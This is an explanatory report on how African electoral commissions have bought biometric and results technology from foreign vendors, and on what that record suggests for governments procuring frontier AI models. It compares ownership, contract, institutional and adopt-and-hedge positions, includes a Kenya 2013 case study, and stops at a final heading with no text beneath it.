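# Imported AI in Government: What African Election Technology Shows About Dependence on Foreign Vendors

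## What states buy when they buy election technology or AI

Election technology is the equipment and software that public bodies use to register voters, check their identity on polling day, and collect and publish results. Over the past two decades, most African states that hold multiparty elections have adopted some form of it and bought much of it from companies abroad. The buyer is usually the election commission, the public body that runs elections. The vendor supplies scanners, cameras, servers and software, and often sends engineers to keep them working. Running elections is a sovereign function, a task that only the state has the authority to perform, like taxing, policing, judging and issuing identity documents. A commission can pay a firm to do parts of the work, but it remains responsible for the result.

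Governments now buy artificial intelligence under much the same conditions. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, come from a small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, and few of the governments that use them employ people who could examine them. African elections provide a long record of governments in that position, because disputed elections leave behind contracts, audits and court files. In 2017 Kenya's Supreme Court annulled a presidential election. *Smart Tech, Old Tricks* (2025), a survey by the Hamburg research institute GIGA, links that ruling largely to the electronic transmission of the vote tallies.

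### A voter's path through a biometric election

Biometrics are measurements of the body, such as fingerprints or the shape of a face, that a computer can compare. In a biometric election, voters first encounter them at registration, when an officer enters their name, identification number and address, photographs them and scans their fingerprints on a portable kit. The vendor may supply nearly all the equipment. *Biometrics and digital identification systems in Africa* (Sani, 2025) lists what the South African–Chinese firm Laxton provided in Mozambique: kits that print a voter card on the spot, solar panels, photo backdrops, registration software, a central server, training, and technical support across the country. The electoral commission decides where and when registration centres open, recruits the officers and rules on who is eligible.

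The records then go to a central database, where software checks for people who have registered twice. It converts each fingerprint into a template, a string of numbers that describes the ridge pattern. It then compares every template with every other and flags pairs whose similarity score is above a threshold. Human reviewers look at the flagged pairs and decide which records to delete, a step called adjudication.

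No commission could check a national voter roll for duplicates by hand. For Ghana's 2020 election, the software firm Neurotechnology reports that its system de-duplicated 17 million voter records. Comparing *n* records with one another takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 145 trillion for 17 million records. At a hypothetical rate of one false match per billion comparisons, the software would still produce about 145,000 false pairs. Real systems combine several fingerprints, and often the face, to make the error rate far lower. Even so, a strict matching threshold lets genuine duplicates through, while a loose one puts more honest voters under suspicion. The vendor's engineers understand that setting best, but the commission is blamed for its consequences.

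This software is already a form of AI. Neurotechnology says its matching is based on neural networks, the broad family of methods that also underlies today's chatbots. *From Promise to Practice* (2026), by the UN Development Programme (UNDP), counts biometric systems among the AI-driven tools that electoral authorities have long used. *Artificial Intelligence for Electoral Management* (2024), by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, also includes biometrics and voter verification among the uses of AI in elections. So African commissions have imported AI for years, though of a narrow kind. A matching engine does one job, and a tester can measure how well it works by planting known duplicates and counting how many it misses.

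Once the reviewers have finished, the commission has a register, which it uses to assign each voter to a polling station and print the lists. Vendors sell software for this work too. Innovatrics' *Voter Management Platform*, for instance, covers the steps from merging old voter data to printing cards and confirming identities on election day.

At the polling station, an official checks that each voter is the person on the list. Where the commission has bought biometric verification kits, the voter puts a finger on a scanner or faces a camera, and the device compares the reading with the stored record. This is easier than de-duplication because it usually takes one comparison instead of millions. In a survey of 130 countries worldwide, International IDEA found that 25 per cent used biometric information to identify voters at the polls, but only 9 per cent checked it electronically. Elsewhere,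 a poll worker looks at a photograph. Commissions that use the devices need a rule for what officials do when one fails, which happens often. GIGA describes devices in Ghana, Nigeria and Uganda that struggled to read fingerprints, held up the queues and sent officials back to manual checks.

Voting itself is still mostly on paper. The Democratic Republic of Congo and Namibia, which pioneered electronic voting machines in the region, are exceptions. Polling staff typically count the ballots by hand in front of party agents and write the totals on a results form. As long as somebody keeps the ballots and checks them, an undetected software fault cannot cause an undetectable change in the result, a property specialists call software independence.

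A results transmission system carries vote totals from polling stations to a tallying centre or a public website. Officials may send the totals by text message, by the short menu codes that work on basic phones, or over the internet. According to *Election Technology and Principles* (2022), the National Democratic Institute's guide to the vendor market, some countries use these electronic figures only as a quick preliminary report and take the official result from paper forms, while others transmit the official result electronically. In many cases an outside vendor designs, hosts and maintains the results website, which the public may watch for hours before the electoral commission declares the winner. GIGA reports that fears of manipulation grew during Nigeria's 2023 presidential election when the upload platform slowed abruptly after voting ended.

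### Who sells the equipment, and how far it has spread

Counts of the countries that use biometrics differ, mostly because they measure different things. International IDEA's *ICTs in Elections Database* shows that 26 of 51 African countries capture both fingerprints and photographs when they register voters, and that 19 of 50 use biometric data to identify voters at polling stations. Each answer in the database is dated separately, and some of the African entries go back to 2014. In *Vingt ans de biométrie électorale en Afrique*, the political scientist Marielle Debos (2026) counts 37 African countries that have adopted electoral biometrics. In 2021, Debos had counted 28 with biometric voter rolls. Part of the gap between Debos's total and the database probably comes from countries that draw their voter list from a civil registry, which the database treats separately.

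Election technology has clearly spread in Africa, whether one counts only biometric checks or digital tools of every kind, from voter databases to results websites. The Center for Global Development's *Biometric Elections in Poor Countries* lists only three African countries that had attempted biometric checks at the polls: Ghana in 2012, Kenya in 2013 and Nigeria in 2015. In GIGA's dataset of 120 presidential elections in 35 sub-Saharan countries between 2006 and 2025, only a few elections used no digital tools.

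Debos says this demand arose because many countries lack a reliable civil registry and because governments wanted to strengthen trust in elections. A country can build a voter list from complete birth and death records, but one without them needs another method, which vendors offer.

Most of those vendors are private companies. Sani names Idemia and Thales of France, Semlex of Belgium, Veridos of Germany and Huawei of China as prominent suppliers of biometric systems on the continent, and describes Idemia as perhaps the dominant one, with operations in 25 African countries. That figure dates from 2020 and covers national identity systems as well as elections. Other election suppliers include Laxton, Neurotechnology and Innovatrics. Sani divides the suppliers into three tiers. Large multinationals own the matching engines and big data systems, specialist firms supply the devices and integrate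 the parts, and local companies such as Nigeria's Seamfix or Ghana's Margins Group run enrolment in the field and adapt the equipment to local conditions. A government that contracts with a local firm can therefore still depend on foreign companies for the core of the system.

There is less competition than the number of vendors suggests. NDI reports that mergers have become more common, so buyers have less choice and an attack on one company can affect more elections. A few states, including India and Russia, have exported systems they built for themselves, but so far only to a handful of countries. Debos (2025) writes in *A Postcolonial Card Cartel* that biometrics companies regard Africa as the "ultimate frontier", a market they have yet to capture fully.

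### The stages of a purchase

Procurement here covers the whole period from when a buyer first identifies a need to when it retires the equipment. The fullest account of election procurement is ACE Project's *Procurement Aspects of Introducing ICTs solutions in Electoral Processes*, a guide for election officials that draws on the UNDP's purchasing rules.

Buying election technology begins with a needs assessment. The election commission works out what is going wrong (such as dead voters on the roll or results that take a week) and whether a machine would fix it. It then estimates the full cost of owning the machine, including purchase, storage, spare parts and disposal. The ACE Project advises starting soon after the previous election, because the buyer has the most influence over cost, quality and timing at the beginning.

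The next step is the specification, the document that states what the system must do. Bidders use it to set their prices, evaluators to score the bids and testers to check the goods. If the commission has not settled its own specification, it may choose whichever product looks most impressive on the day. Worse, a vendor may shape the requirements around its own product. This can lead to vendor lock-in, where changing supplier would cost so much or take so long that the buyer cannot credibly threaten to do it.

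The commission then publishes a tender, an invitation to bid. Bidders may ask questions, and every bidder should receive the answers. A committee evaluates the offers, sometimes after a pilot test, and the commission awards the contract. The UNDP has a protest procedure for losing bidders, and national laws commonly let them complain to a tribunal or a court. Such a complaint can delay the contract while the election date stays the same.

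Election equipment is hard to test fully before it is used. The ACE Project gives the example of a registration kit that must hold at least 10,000 voters and detect anyone who registers on it twice. A full test would require enrolling 10,000 different people. In practice, testers enrol a much smaller group of mock voters, sign the kits off and find any remaining faults in the field. The buyer can then hold the supplier to the specification, because the tender documents normally form part of the contract, but this right becomes less useful as polling approaches.

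Vendors deliver under the same time pressure. Biometric Update's *Guinea updates voter roll with Innovatrics biometrics in just six months* reported that the vendor delivered the hardware, trained the officers and consolidated the data within half a year of winning the tender, which the company called record time. ACE Project warns that when timelines are tight, the buyer becomes highly dependent on the supplier and prices can rise dramatically.

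Support covers repairs, software updates and the engineers on call during the election. It also covers contract management, which means checking that the supplier does what it promised. ACE Project describes this work as important and often ignored. Support should also include an independent auditor, whose role the commission should write into the contract from the start so that the vendor cannot later treat an inspection as an attempt to steal its intellectual property.

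The last stage is exit, when the contract ends and the commission keeps the system running, replaces it or changes supplier. Technical choices made years earlier affect these options. Biometric systems typically store fingerprints as templates, which another company's software may be unable to read. ACE Project therefore relays an international recommendation to keep the fingerprint images too, in a standard compressed format, so that a new vendor can reuse them at the next election. A more recent World Bank guide to buying digital public systems, summarised in May 2026 in Biometric Update's *World Bank unveils DPI procurement guide for more integrated digital services*, suggests that tender documents settle who owns the data, who controls the source code and who may audit the system, and that vendors provide a plan for handing it over.

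### Using a frontier model

Election commissions have started to buy general-purpose AI as well. In an International IDEA survey, commissions in Africa, the Asia-Pacific region and the Balkans reported using AI to educate voters through chatbots in several languages, monitor social media and manage results. A tax office or a health ministry would buy a chatbot in the same way.

Suppose a voter asks by phone where to register. The message reaches an application, a program that adds instructions ("answer only questions about voting") and perhaps extracts from the electoral commission's rules. The application sends all of this to an AI model and passes the model's reply back to the voter. The commission therefore needs four things: the model, the computers that run it, the application, and an integrator, the firm that connects them to the commission's phone lines and records.

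A hosted model runs on the computers of its developer or a cloud company, and the electoral commission uses it over the internet. The commission pays by the amount of text processed or by subscription. It needs no special hardware and can start within days. But it never holds a copy of the model, so the developer can change or withdraw it, or raise the price. Voters' questions may also travel to a data centre abroad.

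The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how the model responds. Anyone may download them, subject to a licence, and run the model on their own machines. The commission can keep the same version for as long as it likes, and no supplier can withdraw it. But the commission needs specialised chips, reliable power, security, and engineers who can keep the service running on busy days. Developers often don't publish the training data, and officials can learn very little about how the model will answer by reading the weights.

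| Part | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the government's own computers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer keeps it, updates it and can withdraw it | The developer publishes the weights and the government keeps a copy |
| Computers | The developer's or a cloud company's, often abroad | The government's, with imported chips in most cases |
| Application | A software firm or the government's own staff | A software firm or the government's own staff |
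| Integration and upkeep | An integrator, often a local firm | An integrator, plus engineers to run the model |

Mixed arrangements are common. A ministry can run an open-weight model on a rented foreign cloud, which makes it dependent on the cloud company but not on the model's developer.

### State capacity and the intelligent customer

Whether any of these arrangements works depends heavily on the people representing the buyer. A low-capacity state is one whose public bodies lack the staff, money or equipment to specify, test and run a complex system themselves. The term applies to a particular function, not to a country as a whole. A government may collect taxes competently but have nobody who can test fingerprint-matching software. Many rich governments are also short of expertise in frontier AI.

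According to International IDEA, the causes of failure that countries cite most often are unrealistic expectations, unsuitable technology and a lack of qualified people to work with it. The lack of qualified people may partly explain the other two, since a commission needs someone who can tell when a product will not do what the vendor promises. Vendors' secrecy adds to the problem. A World Bank primer on biometrics notes that the technology is specialised and often proprietary, so the people who decide on its use have not always had the information they need.

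"Intelligent customer" is the usual term for a buyer with enough in-house knowledge to specify, question and test what a supplier delivers, even if it could not build the product itself. For a voter registration system, the buyer needs staff who can write the specification without the vendor's help, know how changing the matching threshold will affect the voter roll, and insist on a realistic trial before signing. A small team might be able to do this, but keeping that team is harder, because a commission that buys a major system once every election cycle has little for such specialists to do between purchases, and vendors can usually pay them more.

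## Four answers to dependence on foreign vendors

A government with few specialists has to decide what to buy, from whom and on what terms. Writers on election technology and on AI give four main answers. Some say the state should own or host the system. Others accept a foreign supplier, provided the contract lets the buyer inspect the work and leave. Political scientists who study African elections tend to put the independence of the public body using the system ahead of both ownership and contract terms. Some policy researchers and AI companies say governments should use the best foreign systems now and keep alternatives ready. Few people hold just one of these views, and much of the disagreement is about what a government should do first when money and staff are short.

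### Own or host

Supporters of state ownership argue first that a state needs control of its systems. The law may give a state sole authority over elections or taxation, but if a foreign company runs the system and can switch it off, the state can use that authority only while the company cooperates. They propose that the state build a system, host one on government computers or share one with neighbouring countries.

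In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) set this argument in a longer history. They write that outside powers have repeatedly undermined the sovereignty of African peoples, first as colonial states and now as technology companies. They describe American and Chinese expansion into African data centres, cloud services and models as "something of a digital land grab". They also worry about spying, citing a 2020 allegation, which China denies, that surveillance cameras at the African Union's headquarters had leaked footage. Much of their remedy is to build expertise. They call for an African AI Safety Institute and for tests of AI systems in more than 25 African languages, because only 26.8 per cent of the states they looked at showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability.

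The research institute ISS Africa argues for ownership more bluntly. Its *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa's artificial intelligence sovereignty* calls investment by African governments and firms in everything from power stations to data centres "the only path to meaningful sovereignty". Without it, the institute warns, the African Union will be regulating technology that Africa does not own. The institute puts the continent's infrastructure needs at $130–170 billion a year, against current spending of $80 billion, and says AI would add to those needs.

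Others stress the money that leaves Africa. MIT Sloan argues that the value AI creates goes to whoever controls the data, computers, models and talent, so a continent that only consumes foreign platforms will lose much of it in licence fees and hosting costs. UNDP's *Africa's AI Moment* favours shared computing centres where start-ups and universities can train models without renting from foreign clouds. Biometric Update's *Ugandan rights advocate urges Africa to look inwards when choosing biometrics tech* reported in 2023 that Crispin Kaheru of the Uganda Human Rights Commission had made a similar appeal about election technology: "why don't we invest in developing our own systems, software, and applications".

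The news site iAfrica reports that Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya have published draft AI policies since January 2025 that describe dependence on American technology companies as a threat to security and sovereignty. South Africa's draft reached the same conclusion, but the government withdrew it in April 2026 because the AI tools used to help write it had generated fake citations.

### What "AI sovereignty" means

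Sovereignty, the word these governments use, has no settled meaning. JURIST's *AI Sovereignty in South Africa* (2026) credits the term "AI sovereignty" to the legal scholar Luca Belli, who in 2023 defined it as a country's "capacity to understand, muster and develop AI systems" while keeping control over them. ISS Africa's definition also covers companies and institutions and requires only "meaningful autonomy". Segun and colleagues define technological sovereignty as independence and self-reliance, a much stricter standard. A conference of African ministers in Tangier in April 2026 emphasized location, with a call for African data to be stored, processed and governed on the continent, according to allAfrica's *Africa Pushes for Data Sovereignty and Digital Independence* (2026).

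The same system can meet one of these definitions and fail another. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) relays a useful distinction between three terms. Data sovereignty concerns which country's law covers the data, cloud sovereignty concerns where the computers are and who has access to them, and digital sovereignty means national control over information systems in general. Suppose a commission keeps its voter roll in a data centre in its own capital, run by an American cloud company. The commission meets the ministers' test on storage because the data never leave the country. But a US law allows American authorities to demand data from American companies wherever the servers are, so a foreign government may still be able to get the roll.

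Some writers therefore treat sovereignty as a matter of degree. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, give this idea a mathematical form. (Both work for the consulting firm Accenture but write in a personal capacity.) They score a country from 0 to 1 on data (*D*), computing (*C*), models (*M*) and norms (*N*), the last meaning how well AI reflects local languages and values. Sovereignty is the weighted sum

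*S* = *w*<sub>D</sub>*D* + *w*<sub>C</sub>*C* + *w*<sub>M</sub>*M* + *w*<sub>N</sub>*N*

Spending raises each score with diminishing returns. For data, *D* = 1 − e<sup>−*ax*</sup>, where *x* is the money spent and *a* measures how well the country's institutions turn money into capacity. The government then chooses its spending and its openness to foreign technology, *O*, also between 0 and 1, to maximise

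*W* = α*S* + (1 − α)*g* ln(1 + *kO*) − λ*pO*

The middle term is the benefit of openness, scaled by *g* and *k*, and the last is the risk from the exposure it brings, at *p* per unit. A government should open up until a little more openness adds as much risk as benefit, which happens at *O* = (1 − α)*g*/(λ*p*) − 1/*k*, if that value lies between 0 and 1.

The paper concludes that countries need "managed interdependence", but the formula does not prove it. If a government cares only about sovereignty (α = 1), the best level of openness is zero. If it hardly minds exposure (a tiny λ), the best level is complete openness. People who disagree about foreign vendors could accept the same equation and put in different numbers. The parameter *a* matters a great deal for low-capacity states because, where it is small, the first millions spent buy very little sovereignty.

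Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of 72 works, warns that a single score hides what people are arguing about. A model hosted at home may depend on foreign chips and updates, and a regulator with strong legal powers may have too few qualified staff to use them. Tran instead asks "who can revise the decision to deploy?" and divides the question into two tests. Evidence that a system is failing must reach a body with the power to correct it, and a workable alternative must still exist at that point. An election commission could fail both tests even if it owned all its servers.

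A sharper criticism is that sovereignty has become something companies sell. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) describe vendors that now offer governments "sovereign" clouds, language models and "AI factories" (data centres full of AI chips). They use the political scientist Stephen Krasner's four senses of sovereignty: control over what crosses the border, effective authority at home, the exclusion of outside powers, and recognition by other states. A sovereign cloud may provide the first by keeping data in the country, while a foreign company still runs the machines. They worry that sellers will come to define what sovereignty means.

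They compare these deals with twentieth-century oil concessions in the Middle East, under which governments kept formal sovereignty while foreign companies held exclusive rights to land. They admit the parallel is imperfect, since the oil companies came to buy a resource and the AI companies come to sell one. But they think sellers can also take things from a country, and they recommend tracking the data that leave it and measuring how much technology it actually receives.

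African firms also use sovereignty as a sales argument. Cassava Technologies, which builds data centres on the continent, calls for "large-scale sovereign infrastructure" and warns that foreign platforms will take value out of Africa. The warning may well be right, but Cassava's own centres run on Nvidia chips.

In *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, Jili (2026) concludes more generally from research in Kenya that "the pursuit of sovereignty is enacted through dependency". Chinese firms build much of the infrastructure, American firms control most of the platforms, and training schemes meant to make the country independent prepare workers for lower-paid jobs in a global industry. African Business' *Building AI on African terms* (2026) also notes that foreign companies finance, own or govern much of the infrastructure on which these ambitions depend. Supporters of state ownership can accept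 all this and reply that it shows how far ownership has to go. These findings are a stronger objection to the view that a government can become sovereign by renting a local data centre.

### Contract and inspect

People who help run elections usually take the less ambitious view that a state can safely depend on a foreign firm if it secures the right protections before it signs. Governments buy aircraft and vaccines they could not make, and they manage the risk through the terms of purchase. ACE Project and the World Bank guide recommend most of these protections: an independent auditor, standard data formats, clear ownership of data and code, and a handover plan. Another is source-code escrow, in which a third party holds the vendor's code and releases it to the buyer under agreed conditions, such as the vendor's bankruptcy.

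Election observers have made the same case in practical terms. When Zimbabwe bought biometric registration kits from Laxton, opposition parties accused the State Procurement Board of forcing the award on the electoral commission to please the ruling party. NewsDay's *ZESN backs Chinese firm Laxton for BVR* reported that the Zimbabwe Election Support Network, an observer group, wanted journalists to pay less attention to the supplier's identity and to ask who trained the operators, how quickly the company would replace a broken kit, and whether anyone could recover the data from it. In Kenya, the losing candidate Raila Odinga complained to the Supreme Court in 2022 that the election commission had fought every attempt to scrutinize the work of its supplier, Smartmatic.

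Silicon Canals quotes Rachel Adams, founder of the Global Center on AI Governance, as saying that African digital sovereignty "cannot mean total independence from global AI supply chains". Adams says it can mean better procurement rules, clearer accountability for foreign providers, control over sensitive data and investment in local skills. Adams also co-wrote *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, so one person can hold both that paper's view and this one.

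The difficulty is who will use the rights, since an audit clause is worth little to a commission with no auditor.

### Institutions first

In *Digital Dilemmas*, Cheeseman, Lynch and Willis think political conditions matter more than suppliers, and they quote John Githongo, Kenya's former anti-corruption chief, as saying "you cannot digitize integrity". They compared elections in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Uganda and concluded that technology brought the greatest gains where democracy was stronger and the electoral commission more independent. Technology is therefore likely to be "least effective where it is most needed".

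A fingerprint scanner can stop a person from voting twice, but it cannot make officials delete the duplicates it finds or publish results they would rather hide. Nor can it stop intimidation or vote-buying. Yet in an Ipsos survey in early October 2017, 58 per cent of Kenyans agreed that elections using digital technology are "always more free and fair", although the Supreme Court had just annulled one that used it heavily. Cheeseman and colleagues add that trust in the technology makes opposition parties careless about posting their own agents at polling stations, and that its cost leaves donors with less money for observers. Fewer people are then watching the manual count when the machines fail.

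They want buyers to ask whether the commission has the capacity and independence to run the system, whether anything would stop the government from manipulating it, and whether local experts could monitor it. If the answers are bad, they say, a country should not digitise its elections. The other three positions seldom go that far, since they mostly assume a purchase and address its terms. GIGA reaches a similar diagnosis and says leaders often treat technology contracts as patronage for political allies.

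The supplier's origin still matters. Cheeseman and colleagues describe how, before Kenya's 2013 election, the Canadian government offered to help secure loans for the equipment only if Kenya bought from an approved company under Canadian supervision. A donor may narrow a weak institution's choice of supplier before the institution writes a specification.

### Adopt and hedge

The fourth answer stresses what citizens lose when their government refuses foreign AI. If a foreign model can help a nurse or answer a farmer in a local language, people go without that help while the government waits for a home-grown model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites the Tony Blair Institute's judgement that most countries will fall behind because they fail to use the AI already available, and that few need to build their own frontier models. *A sovereignty push is colliding with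 infrastructure reality* (Developments Today) warns that governments that attach strict sovereignty conditions may also lose investment, because investors can go elsewhere.

Munga (2026) reports in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, that many African developers have turned to Chinese open-weight models, which have no per-use fees. Munga writes that "Developers are choosing what China offers", and does not read this as loyalty to China. In Uganda, the makers of Sunflower, a multilingual model, built it on Alibaba's Qwen 3 and then used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. The smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train, needed less computing power, fitted on phones and could learn speech as well as text, which matters where many people cannot read. For Sunflower's makers, changing supplier was a routine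 engineering choice, but a ministry with a live service and thousands of users would probably find it harder.

AI companies have a commercial interest in fast adoption. Munga cites Microsoft president Brad Smith's 2025 Senate testimony that America must win the race to spread its technology as well as the race to invent it. This interest doesn't make the argument about citizens wrong, but it gives the companies little reason to mention the part about hedging.

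After a US export order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide at short notice in June 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, concluded that no dependent state should rely on access alone. They think training frontier models is out of reach for states that start with little capability. Such states can run open-weight or licensed models for sensitive work on computers they control, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs less than $10 million, and a programme of testing and staff training costs tens of millions a year. They also recommend negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional capacity and ordinary cyber security.

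They admit that their hedge has a weak point. In July 2026, Washington was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, so a government's main option and its fallback could both fall under the same jurisdiction. They advise keeping lawfully obtained copies of the weights, along with the machines to run them, rather than relying on a download site.

### A foreign supplier as the neutral party

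One argument against local ownership is that voters may trust a foreign supplier more. In a country divided by party, region or ethnicity, voters may know who owns a local software company and which politicians its directors support. A foreign firm has no local political base, and it has a reputation to protect in other markets. If losing candidates would suspect any domestic supplier, buying abroad may be the only way to get a system that both sides accept. GIGA's finding that leaders steer contracts to their allies lends this some support, since a local market gives them more allies to choose from.

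Hiring foreign vendors has offered limited protection against suspicion of bias. Passanti and Pommerolle (2023) describe how, after Kenya's 2017 election, fraud accusations portrayed the ruling party, the electoral commission and the French supplier Safran Morpho as part of a single plot. Zimbabwe's opposition likewise treated a contract award to a Chinese firm as a favour to the government. A foreign firm may not care who wins, but it wants its next contract, and the people in office influence who gets it. People who distrust the buyer can therefore come to distrust the vendor too.

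Foreign and local work are also harder to separate than the argument assumes. *Technoscientific globalisation from below*, a study of how biometric systems are produced, describes the African software engineers and public institutions that work on them with foreign suppliers. An electoral commission that buys from a company in Paris may still depend on a well-connected local engineer.

### Where the answers overlap and where they part

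The most practical proposals combine several positions. Vota (2026), in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor*, calls access to a hosted foreign model "a subscription with a kill switch" but regards training frontier models in Africa as unrealistic this decade. Vota proposes owning the floor, meaning small open models, local-language data and the phones they run on, and borrowing the most advanced systems on terms a country can walk away from. Vota also wants governments to negotiate as a bloc, because a single country has no leverage over Nvidia or US export policy. Before paying for a project, funders should ask, as an auditor would, where it runs, who owns the data and who can turn it off.

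People who agree on such a list can still disagree about what would make it work. The oldest dispute is over why election systems have failed. If vendors delivered late or hid faults, a better contract or a domestic replacement should help. If governments interfered with their own election commissions, owning the technology could make matters worse, since a ruling party would then control the software as well as the officials. Comparing one country's experience with several suppliers, or similar equipment in countries with stronger and weaker commissions, would help distinguish vendor failures from government interference.

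Supporters of inspection assume that a buyer can enforce its contract with a vendor, but those who want ownership doubt this because the parties are so unequal. The June 2026 episode gives them another reason for doubt, since the order came from a government that had not signed the contracts, and most customers had no contractual remedy.

It is also unclear how much an inspector can learn. Michael Yard of the International Foundation for Electoral Systems, cited by Cheeseman and colleagues, argued that "black box" components shift power from the many to the few. Paper ballots let ordinary party agents check a count without understanding software. Testing a fingerprint matcher takes a specialist, and users may ask a general-purpose model questions that no tester thought of.

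On self-reliance, the two that disagree most are ISS Africa, which wants African investment in everything from power generation upwards, and Woodward and Rogoyski, who think a state should spend its money on running, adapting and testing models that others have trained. They disagree partly about time, because a dam and a national grid may be sensible goals for 2050, but a minister has to choose a system for next year.

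Finally, experience with election technology may be a poor guide to AI. A vendor can withdraw a hosted model in a day, but it cannot easily withdraw thousands of kits already in a commission's warehouse. On the other hand, a government can copy an open-weight model for almost nothing, which it cannot do with election kits. The politics also differ, because the loser of an election has a strong reason to hire lawyers and demand the server logs, while a chatbot's bad pension advice may harm thousands of people who never learn it was wrong.

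## Whether failures came from the supplier or from domestic politics

A verification kit can fail because it is defective, it arrived too late, nobody trained the polling staff, or someone in power doesn't want it to work. A corrupt purchase makes all of these more likely. Yet much of the case for home-grown systems rests on the belief that foreign supply explains why election technology breaks down. Different causes leave different patterns of failure. A defective kit should keep failing at later elections, even after staff know it better, while sabotage should produce failures where they benefit someone.

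There is some evidence of tampering in Ghana's 2012 election. The Center for Global Development cites research by Golden and colleagues, who found that fingerprint machines broke down more often at polling stations without an election observer and in closely contested constituencies. A manufacturing fault would not depend on whether an observer was present, although remote stations may have had both fewer observers and worse electricity.

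### What the cross-country studies found

Cheeseman and colleagues picked Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Uganda because they are all former British colonies with similar electoral systems but differ widely in the quality of their democracy and election management. They used observers' reports, opinion surveys, politicians' statements and their own observation of elections to assess whether each country's elections improved after the technology arrived.

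The sharpest contrast is between Ghana and Kenya. After the trouble in 2012, Ghana's commission trained its staff better and wrote rules for voters whom the kits failed to recognise, in some cases because courts ordered it to. In 2016 neither main party complained about the technology. Kenya also bought better equipment between its 2013 and 2017 elections, and domestic observers found that the new kits failed to verify voters in only 4.8 per cent of polling stations. Faulty scanners cannot explain why the Supreme Court still annulled the 2017 presidential vote, or why the commission's chair and one of its members then complained that government interference was blocking reform.

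The study covers only four countries, so other differences between Ghana and Kenya could account for part of the result, and Cheeseman and colleagues say politics does not explain it fully. The lack of complaints in Ghana in 2016 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the opposition won, and a losing president cannot easily claim that his opponents rigged the official machines. The researchers did not choose the countries to compare foreign suppliers with local ones, so the study cannot directly test whether foreign suppliers made a difference.

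GIGA's evidence is broader. Of the 120 presidential elections in its dataset, 82 led to court cases, and 59 of the 80 petitions it analysed centred on digital tools. It argues that leaders use technology contracts as patronage, citing examples from Tanzania, Liberia, Sierra Leone and elsewhere. But few of the elections were held without digital tools, so there is little to compare the rest with. Losing candidates also choose the grounds for their petitions, so a complaint about a server shows where lawyers expected to find evidence, which may not be where the election went wrong. Many of the procurement cases rest on press allegations. GIGA notes, for instance, that no formal investigation pointed directly to corruption in Ghana's disputed purchase of new kits in 2020.

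For costs, the Center for Global Development paper collects estimates from twelve countries. These are six of them, in US dollars:

| Election | Total cost per registered voter | Biometric technology per registered voter | Fall in the risk of violence needed to cover the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire 2010 | 57.1 | 46.0 | 21.4 points |
| DR Congo 2011 | 11.3 | 1.8 | 4.5 points |
| Zambia 2011 | 13.1 | 2.8 | 1.2 points |
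| Kenya 2013 | 22.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 points |
| Mali 2013 | 7.4 | 2.1 | 2.6 points |
| Tanzania 2015 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 points |

The last column shows how much the technology must lower the probability of post-election violence to pay for itself. This is *T*/*V*, where *T* is the cost of the technology and *V* is the cost of the violence. Assuming that violence costs 5 per cent of a year's GDP, *V* for Kenya is about $2.7 billion. The technology cost $106 million, so it would have to lower the probability by a little under four percentage points.

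This sets a low bar for buying biometrics, but the paper does not estimate whether any country met it. The cost data are also rough. Estimates for Côte d'Ivoire's technology range from $100 million to $266 million, and the table uses the higher figure.

The paper also links high prices to the timing of donor funding. Donors tend to offer money shortly before an election, so commissions need thousands of kits to register everyone within weeks. Tanzania bought 8,000 kits, each of which registered about 30 voters per day. The short schedule, which vendors did not set, therefore accounts for a good part of the cost.

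### Kenya 2013: the same commission, two foreign suppliers

Kenya bought equipment from two foreign companies for its election of 4 March 2013. The same commission was involved in both cases, so comparing them is unusually helpful for separating supplier failures from domestic political ones.

The French firm Safran Morpho supplied the registration kits after a chaotic tender. Twenty-nine companies bid, and four committees reached three different conclusions about who should win. In July 2012 the chief executive of the Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission (IEBC) cancelled the tender. Kenya then turned to the Canadian government, which chose Safran Morpho without a competition. A Canadian state corporation signed a $75 million contract for 15,000 kits, and Kenya paid for them with a commercial loan that added $31.2 million in interest and insurance. Members of parliament later asked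 the attorney general to recover a brokerage fee of 305 million shillings from the Canadian corporation.

The delay cut the time for registration from 90 days to 30, so the commission needed 5,250 more kits than it had planned. It still registered about 14.4 million people, and Cheeseman and colleagues judge that the resulting roll was more transparent than any before it. The equipment worked, although the commission's quarrels had made it more expensive and left less time to use it.

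The verification kits, which came from Face Technologies of South Africa, went much worse. Emails and memos described in *How polls body set itself up for failure in 2013*, a report in the Kenyan newspaper Nation, show that the commission had clear warnings. On 6 December 2012 its technology director, Dismas Ong'ondi, wrote that Face Technologies could no longer supply the specified mobile data connection or provide regional support. He recommended ending the tender, since nobody had signed a contract. The next day a consultant from the International Foundation for Electoral Systems (IFES), an American non-profit advising the commission, proposed using paper lists with photographs instead. The commission's chairman, Issack Hassan, replied, "your advice is bad advice".

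Michael Yard, who ran IFES's work in Kenya, tried again on 10 December. He pointed out that the company would not commit to loading the voter data onto the devices. He said it would rather walk away from a contract worth about $30 million than hire people to do the work because the job would probably not be finished by election day and the company did not want the blame. He suggested going to the second-lowest bidder.

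Hassan later told investigators that the chairman's office had never received Ong'ondi's memo, and that another cancellation, after the failed registration tender, would have brought bad publicity. Political parties were also pressing the commission. The Standard's *IEBC top official admits to supply of wrong gadgets* reported the deputy chief executive's testimony that the parties would accept only electronic identification. According to the company's Kenyan agent, the commission signed on 19 December, eleven weeks before the vote.

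### What failed on the day, and why

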